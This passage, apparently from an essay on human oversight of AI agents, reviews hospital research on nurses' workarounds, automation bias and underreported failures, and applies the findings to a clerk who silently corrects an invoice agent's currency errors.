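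It is harder to say whether the three virtues cause the silence, because nurses behaved much the same way at all nine hospitals and Tucker and Edmondson had no hospital without these norms for comparison. They did notice that managers who were present on the ward were more likely to hear about problems, which fits their account of empowerment. *Nurses' perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice* (Bianchi and Ghirotto, 2021) adds some support for the part about time. Bianchi and Ghirotto interviewed 16 nurses at a Swiss hospital about departing from procedures, and one explained skipping a step by saying that thirty seconds "seems nothing, but it's a lot of time". Some nurses reviewed their shift only after it ended. One did so during an hour's drive home, with nobody there to tell, wondering whether everything had been done and written down.

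### Working around the barcode scanner

The nurses in these studies were mostly making up for missing things and missing information. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes a situation closer to overseeing AI agents, because its nurses were making up for a machine's shortcomings. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the barcodes on its package and on the patient's wristband. The computer then checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right, and alerts the nurse if they don't match. The nurse can override an alert or a failed scan, but has to enter a reason.

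Between 2003 and 2006, Koppel and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings and studied override logs, mostly at five hospitals. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts and doorjambs, or wore them on their arms, so that they could scan without going to the bedside. Others muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients. Many had good reasons for working around the system, because patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, wireless connections dropped out, and some drug packages had their barcode covered by a label reminding staff to scan it.

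For one of the causes, the staff's repair made the fault worse. Batteries in some of the devices ran down during use, so staff charged them continually. This wore the batteries out faster, and one hospital system eventually had to replace them in every machine.

In four of the hospitals, nurses gave drugs 307,698 times in December 2005 and overrode the system 31,772 times (10.3 percent), counting only overrides for which the researchers could classify the reason. A central database held an explanation for each of these overrides. In 24,620 of them, more than three-quarters, the explanation was only that the barcode wouldn't scan, with no indication of whether the trouble was with the barcode, the scanner or something else. Anyone reading the log would have learned that scanning often failed, but not what to repair. A log of an agent's drafts and the overseer's corrections could be more useful,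 since in the clerk's case it would contain both the wrong currency and the right one, though not the reason the agent chose the wrong one.

Koppel and colleagues found that these workarounds and their causes were "neither rare nor secret". Hospital staff often reported them, committees discussed them routinely, and the companies that sold the systems knew about many of them. Koppel and colleagues suggest that the reasons they persisted include faith in the technology, poor communication between hospitals with similar systems, and the division of responsibility for the scanners among many departments. As with the staff shortage at Morrison's engine plant, people reported the failure and the organization mostly left it in place. Reporting did lead hospitals and manufacturers to make changes that reduced several of the workarounds. But *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode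 Technologies*, a 2025 review, still lists unusable barcodes, unreliable networks and a poor fit with nurses' routines among the obstacles.

The comparison with overseeing an agent is flawed because the scanner checks the nurse, whereas an overseer checks the machine. A nurse who scans a barcode from her sleeve is disabling a safeguard, and there is good reason to value it. Koppel and colleagues report that over one year, the systems at the four hospitals gave 23,828 alerts that apparently led staff to change what they were doing. The clerk disables no safeguard when she corrects a currency. She is more like a nurse who can't get a damaged barcode to scan, reads the label carefully, and gives the right drug.

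### What the wider literature can support

The review of 58 studies by Debono and colleagues shows similar behavior in many other places, about half of them in the United States. In one program for entering doctors' orders, an order to start a drug looked much like an order to stop it, so nurses put a STOP stamp on the patient's paper chart to tell them apart. The stamp made a mistake less likely but didn't fix the confusing screen. The program also didn't let nurses change when patients should get their drugs, so they wrote the new times on paper, and the electronic record became wrong.

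Workarounds also spread from senior nurses to junior ones, and after a while the staff of a ward may no longer think of them as workarounds. In one Australian study, nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining them. If a nurse had forgotten to record a drug, a colleague might hand her the chart the next day to fill in. Asking nurses on such a ward to report every error would do little good, because they wouldn't think they had made one.

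The evidence on the consequences of workarounds is much thinner. Debono and colleagues found that most of the studies proposed possible effects without measuring them. One found that nurses who failed to check a patient's identity were more likely to make an error with an intravenous drug. No study measured a benefit to patient safety. The review cites eight studies for the claim that workarounds prevent organizations from learning by hiding problems, but Tucker is an author of four of them. Her work may well be right, but these eight studies are weaker evidence than eight from separate groups would be.

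### The case for adaptation

Many safety researchers think adaptation keeps a hospital running when its procedures don't fit the circumstances, and they would object to treating all this as a list of faults. *Do healthcare professionals work around safety standards, and should we be worried?* (Clark, Lawton and colleagues, 2024) describes a school of thought called Safety II, which defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. On this view, variation isn't dangerous in itself, and people make an organization resilient by adjusting what they do. No procedure can cover every emergency. A nurse who waited for the official supply of linen, for example, would leave a patient lying in a dirty bed.

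Clark and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on staff who worked around safety standards, which described benefits to patients more often than harm. Some workarounds made care more careful. One family doctor, for example, wanted to see the results of every test they had ordered, although the practice's policy was different. Other workarounds are more worrying. In one paper, 73 percent of physicians had moved concentrated potassium, a drug that can stop the heart, from prefilled syringes into empty ones when they thought a patient needed it.

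The review found more benefit than harm, but this is weak evidence for the defense because the review included only papers that took a Safety II perspective. Most of the effects it counted were also people's perceptions, and someone who has just broken a rule for a patient's sake is likely to think it helped.

The defense is still convincing for the repair itself, since nobody would want the nurse to leave the beds unchanged or the clerk to approve the wrong currency. It is less convincing for silence, because a nurse can fetch the linen and also report that it ran out. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a journal on patient safety, treats workarounds as useful information about where a system is flawed, and that information is lost if nobody passes it on.

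One argument from resilience does apply to silence. A nurse who admits to carrying spare barcodes may get a warning and a stricter rule instead of the working scanner she needs. If that usually happens, keeping quiet protects an adaptation that patients depend on. In *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), Debono, Greenfield and others call for a more open dialogue about workarounds and argue that negative attitudes toward them may add to the harm that standard procedures are meant to prevent. The clerk has less to fear from reporting a corrected currency, because correcting it breaks no rule.

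### Whether workarounds harm patients

Tucker, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?*, tried to settle part of this dispute with data on patients. They surveyed 4,741 nurses about how often their units had operational failures, such as missing supplies, and how often nurses there used workarounds. They matched the answers to inspections that checked 21,965 patients, in 262 units at 56 hospitals, for pressure injuries (bedsores) developed in the hospital. These injuries are a reasonable test of nursing because nurses can prevent many of them by checking patients' skin and turning immobile patients about every two hours. Inspectors found at least one such injury in 390 of the inspections.

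Across all units, those with more workarounds did not have significantly more pressure injuries. The result changed when the analysis accounted for how often things went wrong in each unit. In units with few failures, a patient's risk of injury was about 50 percent higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in the workaround score. In units with many failures, more workarounds went with fewer injuries, as the resilience researchers would predict, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

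Tucker and colleagues suggest that the reason for a workaround matters. Where supplies are reliable, nurses have less need to improvise, so a high score may mean they are cutting corners. A further analysis is consistent with this. Three survey questions about breaking rules to save time, for example by marking routine laboratory tests as urgent, reproduced the original pattern. A question about taking supplies from another unit, as the linen nurse did, showed no detectable link with injuries.

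These are correlations, so the corner-cutting may not have caused the bedsores. Nurses who skip steps unnecessarily may also be less careful about turning patients, although the researchers adjusted for staffing and for how well managers responded to concerns. The survey didn't ask whether nurses told anyone about the failures they worked around, so it provides little evidence about silence. For the clerk, the results suggest that repairing a real failure is a very different habit from skipping a check. If she began to approve invoices without opening the originals, she would resemble the nurses whose patients fared worse. An employer who counted both habits as "workarounds" would fail to distinguish this more worrying habit from her repairs.

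### What carries over to people who supervise agents

Few of the failures in Tucker and Edmondson's study resembled an agent's mistakes. About five of the 28 errors (18 percent) were made by other people, such as when someone on the previous shift entered a patient's diet incorrectly in the computer. That is close to the clerk's situation, but five cases are too few to show how people usually respond to it. The other failures were mainly obstacles like the missing linen.

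Some of the reasons for silence should be weaker when the fault is a machine's. A nurse who complains about another department may annoy a colleague whose help she will need tomorrow, and asking for help can make her look incompetent. The clerk can't offend an agent by reporting it, though she might annoy the colleague who wrote its instructions. She also has no patient waiting in the next room. But her repair takes so little effort that she may never think the problem worth raising. The hospital studies can't show which of these differences matters more.

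The observers may also have missed some reporting. Someone who follows a nurse for one shift doesn't hear what she says at a staff meeting the week after, and the committees that discussed barcode workarounds must have learned about them somehow. Observation may also have changed how the nurses behaved. Koppel and colleagues expected nurses to follow the rules more closely while being watched, and *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals. If being watched also made nurses more willing to speak up, the usual rate of reporting would be below 7 percent.

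The observers saw that nurses seldom reported faults, but not whether reporting would have removed them. Tucker and Edmondson do not say whether the manager of intensive care ever spoke to the new nurse about the bed, or whether the same thing happened again the following month. Tucker and Spear do describe one problem that went away. At a 350-bed hospital in the University of Pittsburgh's system, nurses kept losing time looking for the keys to the narcotics. They worked out a secure way for each nurse to carry a key during the shift, which cost very little and saved an estimated 2,900 hours of nursing a year. But Tucker and Spear picked this case to illustrate what is possible, so it does not show how often a problem persists after nurses speak up.

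## Experiments: what makes people report, and what supervising does to attention

Tucker and Edmondson's observations could not show what would have made nurses speak up. Experiments can test this by changing one condition and randomly assigning who faces it. Tucker (2012), in *Fostering Organizational Learning*, reports three such experiments with nurses. Psychologists had already used similar methods to test whether people pay less attention when a machine does part of their work. This matters because overseers can report only the failures they notice.

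### Two missing supplies

The nurses took part at national nursing conferences, and each was paid $10 for about 20 minutes. Each stood at a station in an exhibitor's booth and prepared the 11 a.m. medication for three fictitious patients, using imitation drugs and realistic records. Tucker had secretly left out two things they needed, the digoxin (a heart drug) from one patient's drawer and an insulin syringe for a diabetic patient who was due 8 units.

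Nurses could fetch both supplies from a table that served as a pharmacy. They could also improvise in ways that many hospitals forbid, by taking a digoxin pill from another patient's drawer or measuring insulin with the station's syringes, which were marked in milliliters. The insulin contained 100 units per milliliter, so a nurse who used one of these syringes had to convert 8 units to 0.08 milliliters. If she misplaced the decimal point and drew up 0.8, the patient got ten times the intended dose. In a pilot without a pharmacy table, five of the 25 nurses made this error.

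At the end, a computer prompted every nurse to write down any ideas for making the process more efficient. In the third experiment, with 70 nurses, Tucker randomly varied the distance to the pharmacy.

| Round trip to the pharmacy | Nurses | Mentioned a missing supply during the task | Did so in order to fix the system | Wrote down an idea afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the booth | 24 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
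| About 30 feet | 24 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 21% |
| About 160 feet | 22 | 45.5% | 18% | 68% |

Fifteen of the 22 nurses with the longest walk wrote down an idea, compared with three of the 24 who had the pharmacy in their own booth, although both groups were missing the same supplies. The nurses would not be working at these stations again, so those with the long walk had little to gain personally from writing one down. The trouble the missing supplies caused them seems to have been enough to make them mention the failure.

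Nurses with the long walk were also much more likely to take another patient's pill or use the wrong kind of syringe, and nurses who took either shortcut made more mistakes with the insulin dose. Tucker concludes that making repairs difficult can backfire. The link between the long walk and dosing errors is the weakest part of that argument, because the draft's tables show almost no correlation between the two (0.02). With so few nurses, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in errors.

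Besides distance, the groups also differed in whether the experimenters could see them. The nurses farthest away were out of sight, which may have made it easier for them to break a rule. The experimenters stood in the booth of the nurses with the 30-foot walk, and Tucker thinks this is why those nurses spoke up most during the task.

The published article, *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures* (Tucker, 2016), compares only a near and a far station and reports the same pattern. Nurses far from the pharmacy offered more ideas for improvement but were less likely to use workarounds that complied with policy. A second experiment in the article varied both the difficulty of the repair and the nurses' access to the process owner, the person responsible for the process that had failed. When the repair was difficult, nurses with high access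 used policy-compliant workarounds more often than those with low access. A seminar abstract, *Work Design Drivers of Organizational Learning about Operational Failures* (Tucker, 2014), adds that having a support person within easy reach also led more nurses to speak up.

The furniture maker's clerk is like a nurse with the pharmacy in her own booth. She can correct a currency field in seconds, so the agent's mistake never becomes annoying enough to mention. If the firm made the correction harder, for example by requiring a second signature, she might complain, and her colleague in IT would hear about the sawmill. She might also borrow someone's login, or let the wrong currency through on a busy afternoon. When supplies were missing in the first experiment, 16 of the 79 nurses refused to work around at least one of the problems, so a patient went without medication. Tucker's results suggest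 that a firm shouldn't make repairs harder unless someone is available to help the clerk when she has trouble.

### Paying people, and telling them it is their job

Two of the experiments in the 2012 draft tested ways to encourage reporting without making the repair harder. To give nurses a reason to help whoever came next, one experiment offered 39 of its 79 nurses the chance to earn $5 for a health charity if the next group at the stations finished within six minutes and made no mistakes. Eight of those 39 wrote down an idea, as did seven of the 40 without the offer, so the money made no detectable difference. The most common response, from 29 of the 79 nurses, was to get the supplies in an approved way and tell nobody.

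In the other experiment, 53 nurses each watched one of two three-minute videos. One showed how to draw up insulin. In the other, a hospital's chief executive described searching for supplies as waste and said that finding and removing waste was part of everyone's job. Of the 27 nurses who watched the chief executive, 17 wrote down an idea, compared with four of the 26 who watched the insulin video. There was no sign that the chief executive's video led nurses to take more risks, so it looks like a better remedy than a long walk. But only minutes after the video, a computer asked the nurses for precisely the kind of idea the video had praised. The experiment did not test whether people would still report problems months later, without being asked.

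In each of the three experiments, though, only 13 to 15 percent of nurses spoke up during the task with the aim of fixing the system, and the proportion hardly differed between conditions. Most of those who spoke up asked for a syringe or a pill. Tucker recommends that supply departments treat unusual requests as signs of a fault, since the person asking will rarely describe them that way. An overseer who asks IT how to change a locked currency field is making such a request. If IT simply unlocks the field, it helps her repair the failure but learns nothing about the agent.

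Many nurses didn't mention the missing supplies even when the computer asked them for suggestions. Of the 199 who encountered the problems, 12 percent wrote about the syringe and 8 percent about the digoxin, so Tucker estimates that a problem could be ten times as common as written reports indicate. Still, 23 of the 100 suggestions were about the missing syringe, while others included complaints about noise and about having no phone to call the pharmacy. Anyone who sorted the suggestions would have found the syringe problem but badly underestimated how many nurses it affected.

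The first experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that people stay silent because they are proud of coping alone. Tucker measured what she calls the "hero feeling" by asking nurses whether they felt proud, pleased and accomplished after the task. Those who had given all five medications scored higher, but those who had used a risky workaround did not. Finishing the work seems to have been satisfying however they did it. If so, reporting a failure wouldn't reduce the clerk's satisfaction, but it wouldn't add to it either, because the invoice is already correct.

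The conference setting probably made reporting look easier than it is. The nurses had no real patients waiting and no manager whose reaction they had learned to expect. Tucker thinks the experiments may show an upper limit on how often nurses would suggest improvements at work.

### When managers ask for problems and don't solve them

In hospitals, the people who ask staff about problems also have to act on the answers. In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) tested a program in which senior managers visited the wards to ask about problems. They recruited 92 randomly selected hospitals in the United States and randomly chose 24 to run the program over 18 months. Managers such as the chief executive watched staff at work for 30 minutes to two hours. They also held meetings where staff could raise safety concerns, and then decided which problems to tackle.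 Twenty hospitals completed the program and recorded 1,245 problems. On average, a work area such as an emergency department identified 19 problems and took action on 11.

Before and after the program, nurses rated, on a five-point scale, whether quality and safety were improving where they worked. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the hospitals with the program and stayed at 3.8 in the others. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size, Tucker and Singer estimate that the program lowered the rating by 0.17 points. The effect is small, but they had expected an increase.

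They attribute this to managers raising hopes and then disappointing them. In one emergency department, staff complained of long waits for laboratory results and other problems. The manager spent an entire meeting having them rank the problems, which left no time to discuss solutions, and the department solved none of them. Its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. At another hospital, problems had to go to a committee first, and the safety officer said that when people see no resolution, "it becomes a bone of contention". On one ward, by contrast, managers saw that the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare medication at the same time. They agreed with the staff to move medication preparation to a larger room, and the rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7.

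These cases come from the work areas with the largest changes, and each rating averages the answers of only a handful of nurses. Most of the areas where ratings fell furthest had started with relatively high ratings, so some would probably have fallen anyway. If disappointment explained the declines, ratings should have held up better where managers acted on more of the problems, but the share of problems acted on had almost no correlation (0.08) with the change in ratings. Ratings did improve more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, and where senior managers took responsibility for more of the problems. Hospitals made those choices themselves, so other differences between them could explain these results.

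The hospitals would not share their records of safety incidents, so nobody knows whether failures became rarer. The ratings can't settle the question, because a nurse who has just heard her colleagues list 19 problems might think less of her ward even if it is no worse than before.

Visits from managers sometimes help. In *Motivating through Managing by Walking Around*, Martinez-Jerez, Casas-Arce and Moran (2019) ran a field experiment at a Latin American bank and found that visits raised branches' sales productivity by 10 percent. Selling depends heavily on effort, and a manager's attention may be enough to increase that, but attention alone can't fix a physical problem such as a medication room that is too small.

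Tucker and Singer conclude that hospitals may gain more by acting on problems they already know about than by collecting more reports. Harvard School of Public Health's summary of the study, *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm*, gives the same advice. The furniture maker therefore has a reason to be careful about asking the clerk to write up every correction. If her colleague in IT has no time to change the agent's instructions, she will lose time on the reports and may stop believing that anyone wants them. He could first fix the sawmill's currency, which is easy, and ask for more reports once she has seen that mistake disappear.

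### What an automated aid does to vigilance

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on how people behave when a machine alerts them to what needs attention. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while they watched a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. In about an hour, 100 events occurred. The aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right.

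Students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while students without one missed only 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

The students who used the aid underestimated its reliability and still didn't check enough. It announced 94 percent of events, and they put the figure at about 81 percent. Their estimates don't fit the obvious explanation, that they trusted the aid too much. Telling the clerk that her agent gets 4 percent of invoices wrong might therefore do little to make her check more carefully.

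Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But more than half of the aided students' errors fell on the 12 events where the aid had failed. An employer who compared only the totals would see an improvement and could miss that people had become much worse at catching the machine's mistakes.

Professional pilots miss automation errors too. The World Economic Forum's 2026 article *The oversight paradox* cites error rates of around 55 percent in "classic flight-simulator studies" where pilots had the information they needed to catch the error, but it doesn't name a source. The figure probably comes from *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in which pilots used to highly automated cockpits flew simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed.

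The article uses the figure to support the broader claim that overseers gradually lose their skills, but an error rate from a simulated flight can't show a gradual loss, and Skitka's students had no professional skill to lose. The students did worse within an hour of getting the aid, which is evidence that automation changes where people look. Such a change may be easier to reverse than a decline in skill.

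Mosier and colleagues tried to vary how accountable the pilots were, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing signals that they would have expected but that had never appeared. An overseer who explains in good faith why she approved something may likewise describe a check she never made.

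### Whether meeting failures keeps people alert

The best-known experiment on the subject gives only qualified support to the idea that repairing an agent's work every day could keep an overseer watchful by reminding her that it fails, which would be at least one benefit of unreported repair for oversight. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared people monitoring automation of constant reliability with people monitoring automation of varying reliability. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant kind were substantially worse at detecting its failures. This difference appeared only when people had other tasks as well. When they only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently with both kinds of automation.

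That experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, not few failures with many. The furniture maker's agent is steady, in that it gets the same sort of invoice wrong at about the same rate each week, and the fault persists because nobody reports it. The clerk may do well if she only checks invoices, but she would be more likely to miss errors if she also answered the phone and chased late payments. A developer who reviews an agent's code while planning the next piece of work divides their attention in this way for most of the day.

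The results from Skitka's students give a further reason for doubt. Their aid failed on 12 of 100 events, three times the error rate of the invoice agent, and they still missed many of its failures. They may not have known they were missing them, though, because the experimenters gave them feedback only during practice. Someone who repairs a failure, by contrast, must have noticed it, but Bainbridge doubted that practice on known faults prepares anyone for new ones. None of these experiments had people repair a familiar fault repeatedly and then face an unexpected new one.

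Reviewing an agent's work can also be harder than watching a gauge. The students in Skitka's study could always find the right answer on the screen, so checking would show them when the aid was wrong. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* often did check and still missed the hidden defects, so extra vigilance alone would not have been enough.

### An experiment on overseers who report

Tucker's experiments changed how often nurses suggested improvements, but the nurses were dealing with missing supplies, not supervising machines. Skitka, Mosier and Parasuraman studied people who did supervise machines, but measured whether they caught failures, not whether they reported them. A direct test of the erosion claim would require randomly assigning overseers to report their repairs or keep them to themselves, and none of these researchers did that.

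Such a test could use invoices. Three groups of clerks would check entries from the same agent, which would start with the currency fault. The first group would correct the errors but have no way to report them. The second would also log each correction, but the agent would stay as it was. The third would log corrections too, and the experimenters would fix the fault after the first day. A week later, all three groups would meet a new kind of error, such as a changed bank account, and the experimenters would count how many clerks in each group caught it.

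If clerks who logged their corrections did better than those who couldn't, even though the agent had not changed, then reporting itself would help keep people alert, perhaps by making them think about why the agent fails. If only the group with the repaired agent did better, the unrepaired fault would be the problem, because it uses up attention. The group with the repaired agent might instead do worse than the others, as Bainbridge's argument about idle operators predicts, because those clerks would have had almost nothing to correct for several days.

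The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 80 percent of clerks in one group caught the new error and 90 percent in another did, the experimenters would need about 200 clerks in each group, or 600 across the three groups, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Tucker's three experiments had 202 nurses in total. Giving each clerk several new errors would reduce the number of clerks needed, but only the first error would surprise them.

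## Reporting records: how much of what goes wrong is ever written down

A count of incident reports doesn't show how often failures happen unless people report most of them. Checking whether they do requires another way of finding failures, and the most thorough attempts come from hospitals.

### Why better-led units recorded more drug errors

Amy Edmondson ran into this problem in a 1996 study, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes. She expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer drug errors, but they had more.

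Her paper opens with a patient who had come from heart surgery and had a bag of lidocaine hanging in place of heparin. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient's care before an evening nurse noticed the error. An error like this enters the hospital's figures only if the person who notices it reports it as well as swapping the bags.

Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts and visiting the units every day, and staff could also report errors to them in confidence. The count included errors that could have harmed a patient but didn't. In a survey, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists rated the units. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes.

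The units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching highly tended to have high error rates, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Ratings of unit performance and staff relationships gave almost the same result, as did a count of intercepted errors.

Good coaching is unlikely to cause drug errors, and Edmondson concluded that people in the better-led units were more willing to report them. Several of her results support this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also showed up in the charts. If the better-led units simply had sicker patients or gave more drugs, they would probably have had more harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, but they did not. The independent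 ranking by openness also matched the error rates closely, except in one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that the manager made her feel "on trial".

Suppose that all eight units really made 25 errors per thousand patient days. The unit with a rate of 23.7 would then have recorded nearly all of its errors, and the unit with a rate of 2.3 would have recorded fewer than one in ten. A hospital that rewarded the lowest count would be rewarding the unit that left the most errors unrecorded.

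Edmondson could not show that this is what happened, because she had no measure of undetected errors. With only eight units, even the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Her most direct measure, a survey score for willingness to report, correlated at 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that a low count can mean people are not reporting errors, but it can't show how often that happens or whether open units make fewer mistakes.

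Later research suggests that nurses may make fewer errors when they feel safe admitting them. HospiMedica's *Patient Safety Improves When Nurses Feel They Can Admit Errors* (2012) describes a survey of 54 nursing teams in Belgium, which found that nurses who felt safe admitting mistakes were more likely to report them, and that error rates fell. Greater willingness to report would normally raise the count, so underreporting does not easily explain the fall.

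The ambiguity remains even when there are many reports. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority received 326,672 reports in 2025 and warns that apparent year-to-year changes may only reflect changes in reporting. The furniture maker's manager would have the same difficulty comparing reports from two clerks who check the same agent's work.

### Harm that hospitals did not record

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has measured underreporting more directly. Its reviewers read the medical records of 770 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2018. They found 299 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, and judged that better care could have prevented 43 percent of them (HHS OIG 2022).

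HHS OIG then asked the hospitals what they had recorded about each event, and 154 hospitals answered, covering 266 events. HHS OIG's July 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that about half were missing from the hospitals' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49 percent were in none of a hospital's reporting or surveillance systems, and HHS OIG couldn't tell whether another 16 percent were. The hospitals had recorded the remaining 94 events, or 35 percent.

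*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), an earlier HHS OIG study of the same kind, found that hospitals missed 86 percent of events. HHS OIG takes the drop to 49 percent as a sign of improvement, but the two studies counted different things.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left the hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harm events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
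| Records that counted | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting and other surveillance systems |
| Recorded | 14% | 35% |
| Not recorded | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | No such category | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 |
| Led to changes | 5 of 40 | 11 of 48 |

The earlier study accepted some specialized records, such as infection logs, but the later one also counted events that hospitals had found by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients automatically. These were the most common ways of finding events, and neither requires ward staff to report anything. The share of events that staff reported may therefore have risen much less than the headline figures suggest. The fairest comparison is probably between the 14 percent of events that hospitals had recorded in the earlier study and the 35 percent in the later one, or at most 51 percent if hospitals had also recorded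 all the unclear events.

Hospital staff said that 46 percent of the missed events went unreported because staff didn't consider them harm. In 20 percent of cases, staff couldn't distinguish the event from the patient's illness, and in 16 percent it wasn't standard practice to record such events, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* (Fierce Healthcare gives 18 percent for the latter). Several hospitals required reports only of serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Staff said that only 8 percent of the missed events should have been caught by their systems.

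Mark Graban, a management consultant, argues in Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) that these answers suggest people fail to report less out of fear than because they have learned that reporting isn't worth the effort. The most common answer, that the event wasn't thought to count as harm, fits neither explanation very well, because someone who believes that has no report to hold back. The answers are also weak evidence against fear, since the hospitals gave them to a federal inspector about five years after the events, and few would volunteer that their nurses were afraid.

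The administrators questioned for the 2012 report gave reasons that an overseer of an AI agent might also give. They said staff hadn't reported 11 percent of all events because the harm was small or someone had corrected the problem, and 8 percent because such events happened all the time. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 catheter-related events. Hospitals often train staff to report falls, while catheter infections are so common that staff seem to see them as part of the job. The clerk may likewise report a strange new error by the agent but not the currency mistake she corrects every day.

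### What happened to the events that hospitals did record

HHS OIG knew what hospitals had done about 48 of the 94 recorded events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these 48 and had made changes such as training staff or watching more closely for similar events after 11. If they made changes at the same rate after the other 46, about 8 percent of the 266 harm events led to a change.

One reason hospitals gave for not investigating was that they had immediately known the cause and dealt with it. The repair became a reason to look no further, which is close to the objection to unreported repair. But these events were on record, so reporting alone did not get anyone to look for a wider fault.

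The hospitals in the 2012 report investigated more of the events they recorded, but they did not investigate 12 because they thought these were isolated and unlikely to happen again. They had little basis for judging this, because a hospital that records 14 percent of harm events will record, on average, only one of seven events with the same cause, and that one will look isolated.

Some doctors and hospitals would say HHS OIG counted the wrong thing. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects that most of the "harm" was an expected side effect of proper treatment. In one case, staff correctly gave a feeding tube to a stroke patient who couldn't swallow, and the patient developed pneumonia. HHS OIG includes such cases deliberately. It told BenefitsPRO (2025) that it counts all harm, regardless of cause or preventability. Where nobody did anything wrong, there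 may be nothing to fix, so the objection limits what the 49 percent can show about hidden faults. But it doesn't apply to the 43 percent of events that the reviewers thought better care would have prevented.

All of these events did some harm, and reviewers found them through the traces that the harm left in patients' charts. A failure that a nurse corrects before it reaches the patient may leave no trace. It also falls outside any definition that requires harm, so hospitals are even less likely to record it, though how much less is uncertain. Hospitals in the 2025 report were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm, so less harm doesn't necessarily mean a lower chance of a report, and people may find it less embarrassing to report a mistake that they caught. Still, it would be surprising if hospitals that miss half of the harm they do recorded a larger share of the failures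 that staff corrected in time.

An employer could measure how often its overseers leave failures unreported in a similar way, and more cheaply, because software can save everything an agent does. Someone other than the clerk could compare 1,000 of the agent's original entries with the invoices. At an error rate of 4 percent, the firm would find about 40 mistakes and could check which of them the clerk had corrected and which she had mentioned to anyone. Unlike HHS OIG's reviewers, the firm would also find the failures that had been repaired.

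### Counting small failures as they happen

Nurses can record many more of these failures when recording them is easy. *Real-Time Reporting of Small Operational Failures in Nursing Care* (Stevens and Ferrer, 2016) describes a pilot study in which staff on five units at two Texas hospitals received a pocket card with six categories, such as equipment and medications. When something went wrong, they wrote a few words on the card and added a mark for each time it happened. At the end of the shift, they put the unsigned card in a locked box.

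The 160 participants recorded 2,391 failures over 429 shifts, an average of 5.6 per twelve-hour shift. That is about 3.7 per eight hours, compared with the 8.4 that Tucker and Spear's observer counted, so the participants recorded a little under half of what an observer might have seen, though the two studies took place at different hospitals. In Tucker and Edmondson's study, nurses drew attention to 7 percent of problems. They had to call someone and perhaps annoy them, while the nurses in Texas only had to make an anonymous mark for a researcher. The difference suggests that much of the usual failure to report comes from the trouble and awkwardness of reporting, although volunteers for such a study may also be keener than most.

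Even with the cards, the count depended heavily on who was counting. Half of the shifts had three failures or fewer, and one had 40. The people who reported the most did so in every category, which suggests that they were more willing to write things down and perhaps also had worse shifts. Stevens and Ferrer mention several reasons staff may have missed failures, including that they no longer noticed the common ones.

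Staff spent little time making the marks, but the project as a whole took more effort. Participants needed repeated reminders from managers, researchers and posters, and still handed in cards for fewer than three shifts each on average. The researchers then had to sort 2,391 handwritten entries, and a facilitator helped the units decide what to do about them.

The failures varied widely. On each unit, the ten most common problems accounted for 32 to 43 percent of failures, so a unit that solved all ten would still have more than half of its failures. Stevens and Ferrer worry that staff would tire of working through such a long list. So for most of these failures, repairing them without a report did not hide a single large fault that a manager could have removed. An AI agent's failures may be less varied, as with the currency mistake on the sawmill's invoices.

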